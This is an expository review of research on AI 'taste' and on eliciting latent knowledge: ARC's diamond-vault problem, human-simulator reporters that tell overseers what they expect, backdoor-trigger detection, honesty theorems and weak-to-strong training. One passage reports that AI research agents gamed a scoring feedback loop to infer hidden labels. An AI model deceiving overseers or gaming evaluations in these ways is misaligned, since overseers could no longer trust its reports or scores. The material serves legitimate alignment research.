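The criterion about sharing shows how much a rubric depends on its reader. Someone who knew nothing about jokes could not apply it, since telling which jokes people will pass on is most of what a good judge of jokes can do. Ryle's poor chess player had the same trouble with his memorised tips. The language model could apply the criterion because it had already learned a great deal about jokes from its training text. Spangher and colleagues accept that what can be articulated depends on who applies the criteria. Their articulated share therefore measures how much human judgement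 a model with that training can reproduce from a few words, and a novice given the same rubric would probably capture less.

To find out what the rubrics missed, two annotators compared texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did with texts where the two ratings were closer. They most often mentioned clear writing, a twist, and novelty, but found it hard to say what made a particular text clear or new. The rubrics may have missed novelty partly because the grading model reads one text at a time, whereas the full model has trained on thousands of others from the same community and can in effect compare them. Spangher and colleagues count this as part of absorbing a culture, but it may also be partly a lack of information, which one could fix by showing the grader more texts.

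The gap was also larger where more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). The preferences of prize juries were easier to capture in criteria than those of crowds of voters. This would be expected if some of the missing preference were Collins's collective tacit knowledge, but Spangher and colleagues do not claim that it is. They measured what one trained model could predict and another could not, which does not show that the difference is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. Some of their labels are also rough stand-ins for quality. Citations, for example, measure attention. They also trained the full model only once per task, so its scores partly reflect chance.

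### Choosing by the criteria

A gap in prediction matters in practice if it changes which outputs get chosen. Spangher and colleagues compared the item each predictor ranked first with the one people had picked from several. The full model matched people's choices more often than the criteria did in 13 of 16 tasks. Its largest lead was 17 percentage points, in picking the highly cited paper from a group. When the two predictors disagreed on that task, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria.

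They then tested the predictors on machine-written text. For each prompt they collected 18 outputs from language models, plus some human ones, and ranked them all with both predictors. The full model's top-ranked text averaged around the 70th percentile in the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked text averaged only about the 60th percentile in the full model's. So text chosen by the written criteria satisfied the unstated preference less well than text chosen by the full model satisfied the stated one. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria ranked first a scene between a master and an apprentice with plenty of dialogue and rising action, while the full model ranked first a quiet first-person account with a distinctive voice. Each predictor ranked the other's top choice about tenth of 22.

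Spangher and colleagues liken this to Goodhart's law, but the evidence is weaker than the comparison suggests. No person judged the machine-written texts, so both predictors could be wrong about them. The full model also receives the criteria's scores as input, which alone would produce some of the asymmetry. The text that scored highest on the criteria was still better than a random pick, which would land at the 50th percentile on average. Gao and colleagues found that quality began to fall only under heavy optimisation, and nobody has yet optimised for these criteria that heavily. A reinforcement-learning run would show whether training on the criteria steadily drives out the qualities they miss, but Spangher and colleagues left that to future work.

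### Learning from what journals published

If written criteria lose part of a judgement, one alternative is to train on the records that the judgement leaves behind. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, did this with academic publishing. They sorted journals in eight fields into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", and used a fixed procedure to reduce each article to a short pitch containing its question and theoretical framing. The pitch left out the journal, the authors, the methods and the results. They then trained language models to predict the tier from the pitch, and tested them only on articles that appeared after June 2025.

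In management research they could also recruit people. The test had 120 pitches, 30 from each tier, so guessing would give 25%.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best model trained on publication records | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of expert editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Average of 11 leading general models, March 2026 | 31.1% |

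The best model was small, with 4 billion weights, and was trained on 4,479 pitches. The general models had a written rubric based on experts' criteria, and they rated pitches too highly. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier. The expert figure leaves out 31 pitches on which the vote was tied.

Part of the trained model's lead comes from having learned where the tiers begin and end from thousands of labelled examples, which the experts and the general models did not have. Gong and colleagues also ran an easier test that removes most of this advantage, in which a judge only had to say which of two pitches came from the better tier. GPT-4.1, a larger model, was right 76.0% of the time before training on the records and 84.3% after. GPT-5.2 High, a general model, reached 78.7%. The general models could therefore already order the pitches fairly well, and training on the records added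 several points. The human experts also agreed much better on the order than on the exact tier.

One might also object that a journal's tier reflects prestige or fashion more than merit. Hiding the names of journals and authors rules out the crudest version of this objection. Gong and colleagues also argue that surface cues don't give the tier away, because the same models scored near chance before training. This argument is weak because an untrained model may not know which cues go with which tier, and training could have taught it that.

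The team also tested the models on pitches cut down to brief statements of the idea. GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but that of a smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The small model had evidently relied on the wording or detail of the full pitches, and the large one much less. To test whether the models were learning passing fashions, the team trained one on articles from 2015–2020. It scored 46.7% on the new articles, against 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent ones. Most of what the older model had learned still applied after five years of changing topics, but some did not. It also called too many pitches "exceptional", perhaps because the top journals had become harder to get into.

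These tests do not separate merit from prestige, because they cannot rule out a leading journal's lasting preference for certain kinds of question. Gong and colleagues call the tier a proxy and warn that the models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. Their models have learned what the leading journals publish. Finding out whether that work is also better would require a measure that does not depend on journals, such as whether the findings hold up.

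Writing the reasoning out did not help. Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that reasoned in words before choosing a tier, and it reached only 40.3%. They tried just one such set-up, so this is weak evidence about the approach in general.

The trained models learned some mixture of merit and convention from the recorded decisions of editors and reviewers. Training stored that mixture in the models' weights without anyone having to state it. An author whose pitch such a model rated "limited" could not learn from the model which standard the pitch had failed to meet.

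### Taste as agreement and taste as results

Researchers have started to measure "taste" in models directly, and their results seem to conflict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A language model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. They worked alone at first, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

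The researchers' first preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% among revised preferences held with strong confidence. The recorded discussions showed that some disagreements had mundane causes, such as one person misreading a proposal (17%). Others were substantive, with researchers expecting different things from a technique (23%) or giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility (21%).

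For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the rest were close to chance. With 92 pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way.

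Critics objected that neither side had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. The models produced a few thousand words of reasoning at most. Some evidence supports this objection, since discussion improved the researchers' agreement and Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. The comparison is also uneven, because the labels come from people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model answered alone. But most of the other models did not improve consistently with more reasoning. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

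The other result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave models and 24 human experts the same eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model on. Each participant decided only which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding model, the same for everyone, did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised processor.

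Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how quickly an attempt reached a given score. If the best expert attempt needs 40 hours of computing and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model has twice the taste. By this measure Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the taste of the best expert on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. *TASTE* scores a model on whether it agrees with experts, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks where it disagreed. *TasteVal* scores choices by how well they worked, whether or not an expert would have approved. It also lets the model learn as it goes, because each experiment returns a result before the next choice. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that give quick feedback and are easy to score, and they gave the model each problem already defined.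 A safety proposal often has no such score, and the judge has to decide before anyone has tried it.

In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also judged taste by results, but gave the tested model no chance to learn along the way. They searched records of AI agents working on long programming and research tasks for *decision forks*, points where the work could have gone in two directions and the record shows which one turned out better. Sometimes two attempts at the same task had diverged, with one succeeding and the other failing. Other times a single agent had reached a dead end and turned back. The tested model gets the task, the work up to the fork and the two options, and has to pick one.

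The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 59.7% of the 502 questions correctly. This is a much better result than Fable 5's 60%, because Pan and colleagues asked each question twice, with the options in both orders, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right. Guessing would therefore score 25% instead of 50%.

The models averaged 62.3% when the work before the fork already contained a decisive fact, but only 21.0%, slightly below guessing, when it would take substantial further work to settle the matter. Setting two of the models to reason for longer made almost no difference. At many of the hard forks, the models may therefore have lacked the evidence to decide, and a human expert at the same point might have done no better. Pan and colleagues did not test that. Their human reviewers agreed with almost all the labels on which they had a clear view, but they had already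 seen how things turned out.

Results can also serve as training material. Pan and colleagues gave one copy of a model the better option at each fork and had it write out its reasoning. They then trained a second copy to reproduce that reasoning without being told the answer. On tasks it had not trained on, the second copy's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When it wrote advice for a coding agent on 41 such tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%, and perfectly correct advice would have brought it to 39.0%. But the agent also learned from the advice which decisions to watch out for, because the forks came from earlier attempts at the same tasks. Pan and colleagues did not run a comparison with random advice at the same forks, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the model's judgement.

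## When a system knows more than its overseers, what would make it tell them?

Developers can train models on journal decisions, expert preferences and experimental results, but some facts have no such record. To predict what a woman called Alice will say next, a model may need to represent internally what she is thinking. Developers can check its predictions against what Alice says, but they have no record of her thoughts to help them check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?"

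In 2020 Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on learning from people's comparisons, called facts of this kind *inaccessible information*. People can reach some information by checking it against information they already have. They can reach more by transfer, when the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right also gets other answers right. For example, a model that has learned to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next year correctly, though Christiano was unsure that it would. Information is inaccessible if no chain of these two steps leads to it. Alice's thoughts are probably inaccessible, because training a model only on her speech would not produce the extra machinery it needs to describe her thoughts in words.

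Doing without information of this kind is harmful. Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by running quick experiments on easily measured results. Like the machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the company would run down whatever it did not measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

Developers could try to train the missing machinery by rewarding true answers where they can check, and plausible, consistent answers where they cannot. Christiano feared that the model would then learn to give whichever answer scores best, which is the true one when the question is checkable but the most believable one when it is about something like Alice's thoughts. A model that already predicts people well would need only a small addition to do this, whereas honest reporting might need new machinery for every kind of hidden fact.

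The score-seeking policy may not take more steps than an honest one. It may decide what to say without ever working out the truth about Alice, and an honest model also has to model the listener to decide which true things to mention and in how much detail.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this worry into a problem specific enough to work on. The report set out the research plan of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano had founded.

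"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary vault full of sensors, locks and traps that guards a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for its owner to operate, so a computer runs it. The computer uses a *predictor*, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A reward model learns from people's ratings how to score predicted footage. A search program then looks for the actions whose predicted footage scores highest, so nobody has to understand the actions.

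Some of the best-rated actions may let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or feed the camera a false picture, and the footage would still look perfect. More cameras would help, but a capable enough search might find actions that fool those too, and Christiano and colleagues did not want owners to have to outwit their own security system.

But to predict correctly what a doctored camera will show, the predictor must represent the doctoring somewhere. This is *latent knowledge*, information that a model uses internally but does not necessarily report. So the developers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy cases, where a weak program runs the vault and people can tell what happened. They hope it will also answer truthfully in cases people cannot follow.

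To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node has a rule that gives the probabilities of its values based on the values of the nodes pointing to it. Anyone who knows the values of some nodes can use the net to compute probabilities for the rest. The person's net might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there.

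A *direct translator* converts the predictor's nodes into the person's. It finds the diamond among the points in space and reports which of the person's values fits that location. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

Suppose that a person expects a theft on one night in 100, and expects one theft in 100 to leave the picture undisturbed. If the footage shows the diamond in place, the chance of a theft on her view is

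(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000. The predictor's net also covers the camera's wiring, and might put the chance of a theft at 99% given the same actions. The human simulator reports the person's figure, and the direct translator reports the predictor's.

Asked whether the diamond is still in the room, the two would answer as follows:

| | Footage | What happened | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
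|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Diamond in place | No theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Empty stand | Theft | No | No | No |
| Training | Someone tapes a photograph to the lens | Theft | No | No | No |
| After training | Diamond in place | Theft behind a false picture | None | No | Yes |

Both reporters fit every label, so training on the labels could produce either one. Their answers differ only when someone has tampered with the camera in a way that people cannot detect, which is when the owner most needs the reporter.

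When some labels are wrong, training favours the human simulator, because it rewards agreement with the labels. If thieves fool the labellers in 10 of 10,000 cases, the direct translator disagrees with 10 labels and the human simulator with none. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains that a single wrong label is enough to make "tell the truth" fit the data less well than "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth".

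Christiano and colleagues thought developers could probably handle such mistakes. Developers could penalise an answer only when a labeller is confident that another is clearly better, have a second model point out how the labeller might be wrong, and recheck the few labels that most affect the result. If training also had some built-in bias towards the direct translator, it could tolerate a small number of errors. Creating that bias is harder, because the two reporters would score equally well even if every label were correct.

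### Better labels

The report proceeds as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it would produce a bad reporter. That world can be unlikely, but it must be coherent. The reporter's answer in that world must be clearly wrong, and the predictor must clearly contain the information needed to correct it. The builder then tries again. A strategy must also add little to the computation needed to train the system, since otherwise developers might skip it.

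The builder's first idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. The observers check for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notice nothing. A reporter that imitates the observers gets the label wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

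The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter matches every label the operator can supply, but it still fails if the vault's computer later exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder therefore tries to teach people more, using AI assistants that speed up scientific research and explain what they find. The breaker replies that people could still know less than the predictor, even if the assistants are honest and work perfectly. The predictor learned through gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights during training, which may reach some knowledge far more efficiently than science does. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold could take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why. People might never catch up with the predictor within the allowed budget,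 and the reporter could simulate the best-informed person the budget can produce.

Imitative generalisation aims to let people take over the machine's knowledge without rediscovering it. It searches for changes to the person's own Bayes net that would let the person predict the footage as well as possible. The breaker objects that the best net for prediction may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". A person who adopted that net would predict the footage very well but have no idea how to answer the question.

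### When the categories do not match

Christiano and colleagues call this last difficulty *ontology identification*. An ontology is a set of categories for describing the world, and the problem is to find which parts of the model's categories correspond to ours. A model might represent atoms where people think of solid objects. Or it might use broader patterns than people do, and predict social trends without representing any individual's beliefs. They worried most about a messy mismatch that fits neither description, because they already saw a lot inside large language models that nobody could recognise.

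Their most precise example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Imaginary people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block. From these counts they have learned to recognise a few kinds of object, including one of size five that moves diagonally, which they call D. The predictor has learned the rules for individual cells and has no separate category for objects.

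A direct translator must know that a D is a particular pattern of five cells, and look for that pattern in the predictor's simulation, to answer whether there is a D at some location. A human simulator extracts the counts and infers from them what people would infer. People shown the right correspondence might recognise it at once, in far less time than they would need to discover the rules. But Christiano and colleagues could not say how people would confirm a correspondence for any net that training might produce.

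They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty. Another part of that difficulty comes from predictors that learn or plan while they run, and so build up further knowledge in places the reporter was not designed to read.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

The labels cannot separate the two reporters, so the builder next adds a penalty, based on how each reporter works, to the error that training minimises. If both reporters have the same error, training favours the one with the smaller penalty.

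A penalty on complexity helps only if the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. It may be simpler when the predictor is small, because it needs only a recipe for each concept, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model stays about the same size as the predictor grows, and the recipes may get longer. Suppose the human model takes up 1,000 units of storage and each cell in a pattern adds one unit to the translator. The translator is then smaller if the objects in question have 100 cells, and larger if they have 10,000.

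The builder can penalise computation time instead. A human simulator has to work through the person's whole net to answer even a simple question, whereas a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has ten trillion nodes, finding the answer among them could take longer than imitating a person, at least on questions that are easy for people. Christiano and colleagues had not ruled out this strategy. A training set with hard enough questions might give the direct translator a lasting advantage, but they did not know how to build one. Deciphering an encrypted message, for example, is hard enough, but neither reporter could do it.

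In a subtler approach, the builder penalizes the reporter for all the computation behind the activations it reads. This is meant to favor a direct translator, which can stop as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, over a human simulator, which needs the footage that the predictor produces last. For example, if a thief puts up a fake screen that rips an hour later, the human simulator has to wait for the rip before it can tell what a person will believe.

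The breaker's counterexample is a careful thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are sure to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may still steal it. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as *either* the diamond is sure to be safe *or* people are sure to think so will therefore finish sooner than an honest one.

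Another strategy penalises reporters that work equally well with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a suspect Chinese translator with a recording in Klingon. If the translator "translates" it just as fluently, they have been making things up. A bad reporter could pass this test by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and producing nonsense if it is not. Checks for consistency across many cases would make cheating harder. Christiano and colleagues admitted that their argument against such checks was far from conclusive.

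None of these strategies worked in the worst case. Christiano still put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### What outsiders proposed

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for strategies that could handle every counterexample it had listed. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. A proposal could win a prize without solving the problem, as long as finding a counterexample to it required a new assumption. The Center published counterexamples to the main types of proposal, which made up about 90% of the entries.

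One family of proposals would reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI system, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's activations. The truth about the vault should help with that much more than a person's mistaken beliefs would. But a reporter could hide a code in its answers to questions people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

Another group of proposals relied on continuity. Over a series of attempts, a thief might put up a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator's answers would hardly change between attempts. The human simulator would report a theft each time until the screen went up too fast to see, then abruptly report that all was well. Developers could penalise such jumps, but only if they could tell from the predictor's activations that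 the world had barely changed. That could be difficult if the predictor stored facts as sentences, because adding "not" changes a sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning.

Some entrants hoped to keep the reporter honest by training it alongside a predictor that gradually grows more capable. At each stage, a small update to an honest reporter might be simpler than a switch to imitating people. This fails if the predictor acquires an entirely new way of representing the world, because an honest reporter would then need a new translation. Others proposed training the reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolating to a perfect one, an idea close to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). The reporter might instead learn to imitate an evaluator slightly better than any in the training data, and that evaluator could still be fooled.

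After the contest, Mark Xu, one of the original report's three authors, put the chance of a full worst-case solution at "maybe 1/3rd".

### Doubts about the problem

All the counterexamples assume that a model's categories could be very different from ours. The researcher John Wentworth has argued that they probably won't be. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that most details of a system stop mattering at a distance. The position of each molecule in a balloon makes almost no difference across the room, while the balloon's size and pressure may. Different learners that have to predict the world would therefore learn much the same few summaries of what still matters, including everyday human concepts.

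If Wentworth is right, the predictor probably has something close to a "diamond" node, and the direct translator is simple. The counterexample to the complexity penalty would then fail, because it requires a long translation. But this alone would not favor one reporter over the other, because the predictor would probably also contain a good model of human beliefs, and a reporter could read either.

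Others accept the counterexamples but doubt that anyone needs a guarantee against them. Christiano and colleagues describe two hopes common among optimists. One is that training on easy questions will carry over to hard ones, or that some other practical method will work. The other is that the problem will arise only for systems far beyond human ability, and that people could use weaker, safer systems to solve it before then. One commenter on the contest results argued that demanding a worst-case solution rules out the most promising approaches, because any method has to assume something about the structure of the models it is applied to.

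Christiano and colleagues answer that a method that works on today's systems could fail with little warning soon after systems surpass people, and that a researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Both points are fair, but a counterexample on paper shows only that a strategy can fail. A developer choosing between imperfect methods also needs to know how often each would fail.

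A third group of critics questions whether there is always a fact to report. "What is Alice thinking?" may have no single right answer if a definite thought is only a rough human description of what goes on in her head. An honest model would then have nothing definite to translate. In the discussion below *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the vault problem, Charlie Steiner extended the worry to diamonds. He argued that whether something is "the same diamond" depends on how people model the world, and that a system under pressure to find exceptions may discover cases where that model fails.

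The report deliberately excludes such cases and requires a model to answer only questions that would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. A model that represents a chair as ever-changing physical fields should still answer "yes" when the chair's owner asks whether it is the one she sat on a minute ago. If somebody has since replaced the chair with a lookalike, "yes" would be clearly wrong. But suppose people believe that bad air causes flu and ask whether there was bad air at a party where ten guests fell ill. A model that represents viruses has no clearly correct answer to give, so the report does not require one.

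This restriction makes the vault problem well defined but leaves out much of what people judge tacitly. Whether an essay is good or a research idea promising is, in this respect, more like the question about Alice than the one about the diamond, so a complete solution for the diamond would not necessarily cover such judgements.

### From answers to reasons

In November 2022 the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a way to protect the diamond without training a reporter to answer questions. Overseers would collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and find an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce the prediction that it will appear. For each new case, they would check whether the same explanation holds.

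Normally the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because somebody designed the fake to match. The usual explanation would fail even if the fake were a perfect copy, atom for atom, because the original atoms did not stay in place. The owner would only need to know that the picture looked right for an unusual reason, without understanding the trick.

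The plan required a mathematical definition of "explanation", a way to test whether an explanation applies to a new case, and a way to find explanations. The Center warned that finding them might be impossible. As an experimental test, it suggested training a network to behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger, then trying to recognise the triggered inputs from how the network processes them. In a related experiment, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that detectors that read a model's internal features picked out anomalous cases very well, but only on some tasks.

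*Competing with sampling* describes how the Alignment Research Center turned in 2025 to a more basic problem, estimating a network's behaviour from its weights better than one could by running it on random inputs. Random tests easily miss rare behaviour. If a system fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of finding no failure. The new method calculates how a whole range of inputs spreads through the network, layer by layer. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it clearly beats sampling for simple, wide networks with random weights. It has not yet been extended to trained networks, which are the ones that could hold latent knowledge.

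Detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons is now an optional part of the Alignment Research Center's plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a member of the group, speaking for himself, writes that this work is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has yet turned the hope of such detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

### What mathematicians have proved

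Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the problem a formal definition. They separate truthfulness, which means giving the correct answer, from honesty, which means giving the answer one considers most likely. If P is the probability according to the system's own model of the world, then the answer y to a question about some variable Y is honest when

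P(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the system observes)

for every other possible answer y′. A poorly informed system can be honest and wrong.

Their first, encouraging result is that, in suitable environments, a system with enough capability and information to get Y right will give the same answers whether it is honest or truthful. Rewarding correct answers therefore also rewards honesty, wherever developers can tell which answers are correct.

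The trouble starts with the evaluator, who may be a person or an automated check. Friedl and colleagues call a system that always gives the evaluator's best guess an *evaluation simulator*, which generalises the human simulator. They prove two things about it:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, every system that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator.
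- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training method is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training.

Suppose engineers label pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. A system that predicts whether code works and a system that predicts what the engineers would say would both match every label in training. They differ on code with a fault too subtle for the engineers to find, and the training set contains no such code.

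The first result explains exactly why labelling errors are dangerous, but it concerns ideal systems that earn the maximum reward. A real network earns less, so it might not copy a few rare mistakes. The second result shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. Both assume that the system and its developers use the same variables, so they set aside the problem of ontology identification. Dropping that assumption would presumably make the problem harder.

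The paper's title is therefore stronger than its theorem. The proof rules out a guarantee only for methods that treat systems alike if they behave equally well in training. Developers can avoid this limit by using information other than behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on a model's internal workings. Ordinary training doesn't treat such systems alike either, because it reaches some solutions much more readily than others. Only experiments on real networks can show whether it reaches honest solutions more readily than dishonest ones.

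## Can training on what people can check carry over to what they cannot?

Researchers can test this only on questions with known answers. They hide the correct answers during training, or replace them with worse ones, then use the correct answers to score the model. They have tried training with weak labels, labels for easy questions, no labels, and labels that come with a description of whoever gave them.

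### Learning from a weaker teacher

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for a system that knows more than its supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. They trained the large model on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure of success is

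performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the copy with the perfect teacher. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 12 of 30 points, or 40% of the gap. A student that copied its teacher exactly, mistakes included, would recover nothing.

A student might beat its teacher because it learned a great deal from text before this training began. If it can already tell a sound inference from an unsound one, the labels only have to indicate that people want this distinction. The teacher's mistakes may be harder to learn than the distinction itself.

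Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when teacher and student were close in size, and almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Students did worst on the task that depends most on tacit judgement, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap on that task, and almost never more than 20%.

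Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On some tasks the added term helped little or made results worse, for instance when the teacher was almost as good as the student.

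The term seems to work by discouraging imitation. Without it, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when the teachers are human. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and very little text from small models, so they should be able to predict human mistakes much more easily than those of small models. The experiment may therefore understate the danger of the human simulator.

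They also worried that the large model had seen many of the answers in its original training text. To check, they used an old image classifier to teach a newer model that had never seen a category label, and the student still clearly outperformed its teacher. So prior exposure to the answers does not fully explain the improvement.

These results are from 2023, and a later project improved on them a great deal, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning existing methods on a set of chat preferences, and had recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on programming, while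 the runner-up recovered 75% on mathematics and made programming worse.

One of the agents' more successful methods treats the teacher's label as the word of an unreliable witness. Suppose the strong model, before any training, puts the chance that answer A is better at 80%. The teacher picks B, and on examples like this one the teacher is right 60% of the time. The chance that A is better is then

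(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

so the student trains on a label that still favours A. The method estimates the teacher's reliability from features of each example, such as how confident the teacher is, and repeats the calculation as the student improves.

When the team tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training data, accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise. The untrained model's leanings between the two answers were too weak to correct the teacher's verdicts. In the example, a starting chance of 50% would have left the teacher's verdict unchanged. The team suspect they drew out those leanings badly, because they asked the model to answer with only "A" or "B".

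The 97% also depended on help that would be missing in a real application. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they learned what share of the gap they had recovered, a figure computed from the correct answers. Some agents exploited this by changing one prediction and inferring the correct label from whether the score rose or fell. Others skipped the teacher by running the programs they were supposed to judge, or by choosing the most common answer to each mathematics problem. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

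### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers can also avoid bad labels by training only on questions easy enough to label well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, in some cases training models on third-grade questions and testing them on college-level ones. Compared with a model that had no labelled training, training on easy questions gave 70–100% of the improvement that training on hard questions gave. When labels for hard questions were expensive or often wrong, training on easy questions could even work better.

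*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found, less encouragingly, that training on easy questions did not consistently help with harder ones, nor the other way round. The gains were largest when the training and test questions were about equally difficult. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how each team measured difficulty, because Hase and colleagues had found that which questions count as hardest depends on which of several sensible measures is used. They had also seen signs that the benefit shrinks once the gap in difficulty between training and test questions is wide enough, and they could not rule out that their models had memorised answers to the hard questions.

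If training carries over only to slightly harder questions, developers might proceed in small steps, using the model from each step to label the questions for the next. Burns and colleagues tried something similar with model size, having a small model teach a medium one, which taught a larger one, and so on. This helped considerably with chess, only a little on the language tasks, and not at all with people's preferences. Each step also passes on the previous model's mistakes.

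### Answers that fit together

The third approach does without outside labels. Jiaxin Wen, who had led the 2024 study of misled raters, and his co-workers start from a pretrained model and search for the set of labels that fit together best by the model's own lights. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a set of labels by

score = α · Σ ln P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

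The first term is high if the model can predict each label from the others. The second subtracts points for simple contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The weight α balances the two terms.

One of their examples has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. With α = 1 and invented probabilities, the scores might be:

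| Claims labelled true | Chance of guessing each label from the rest | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |
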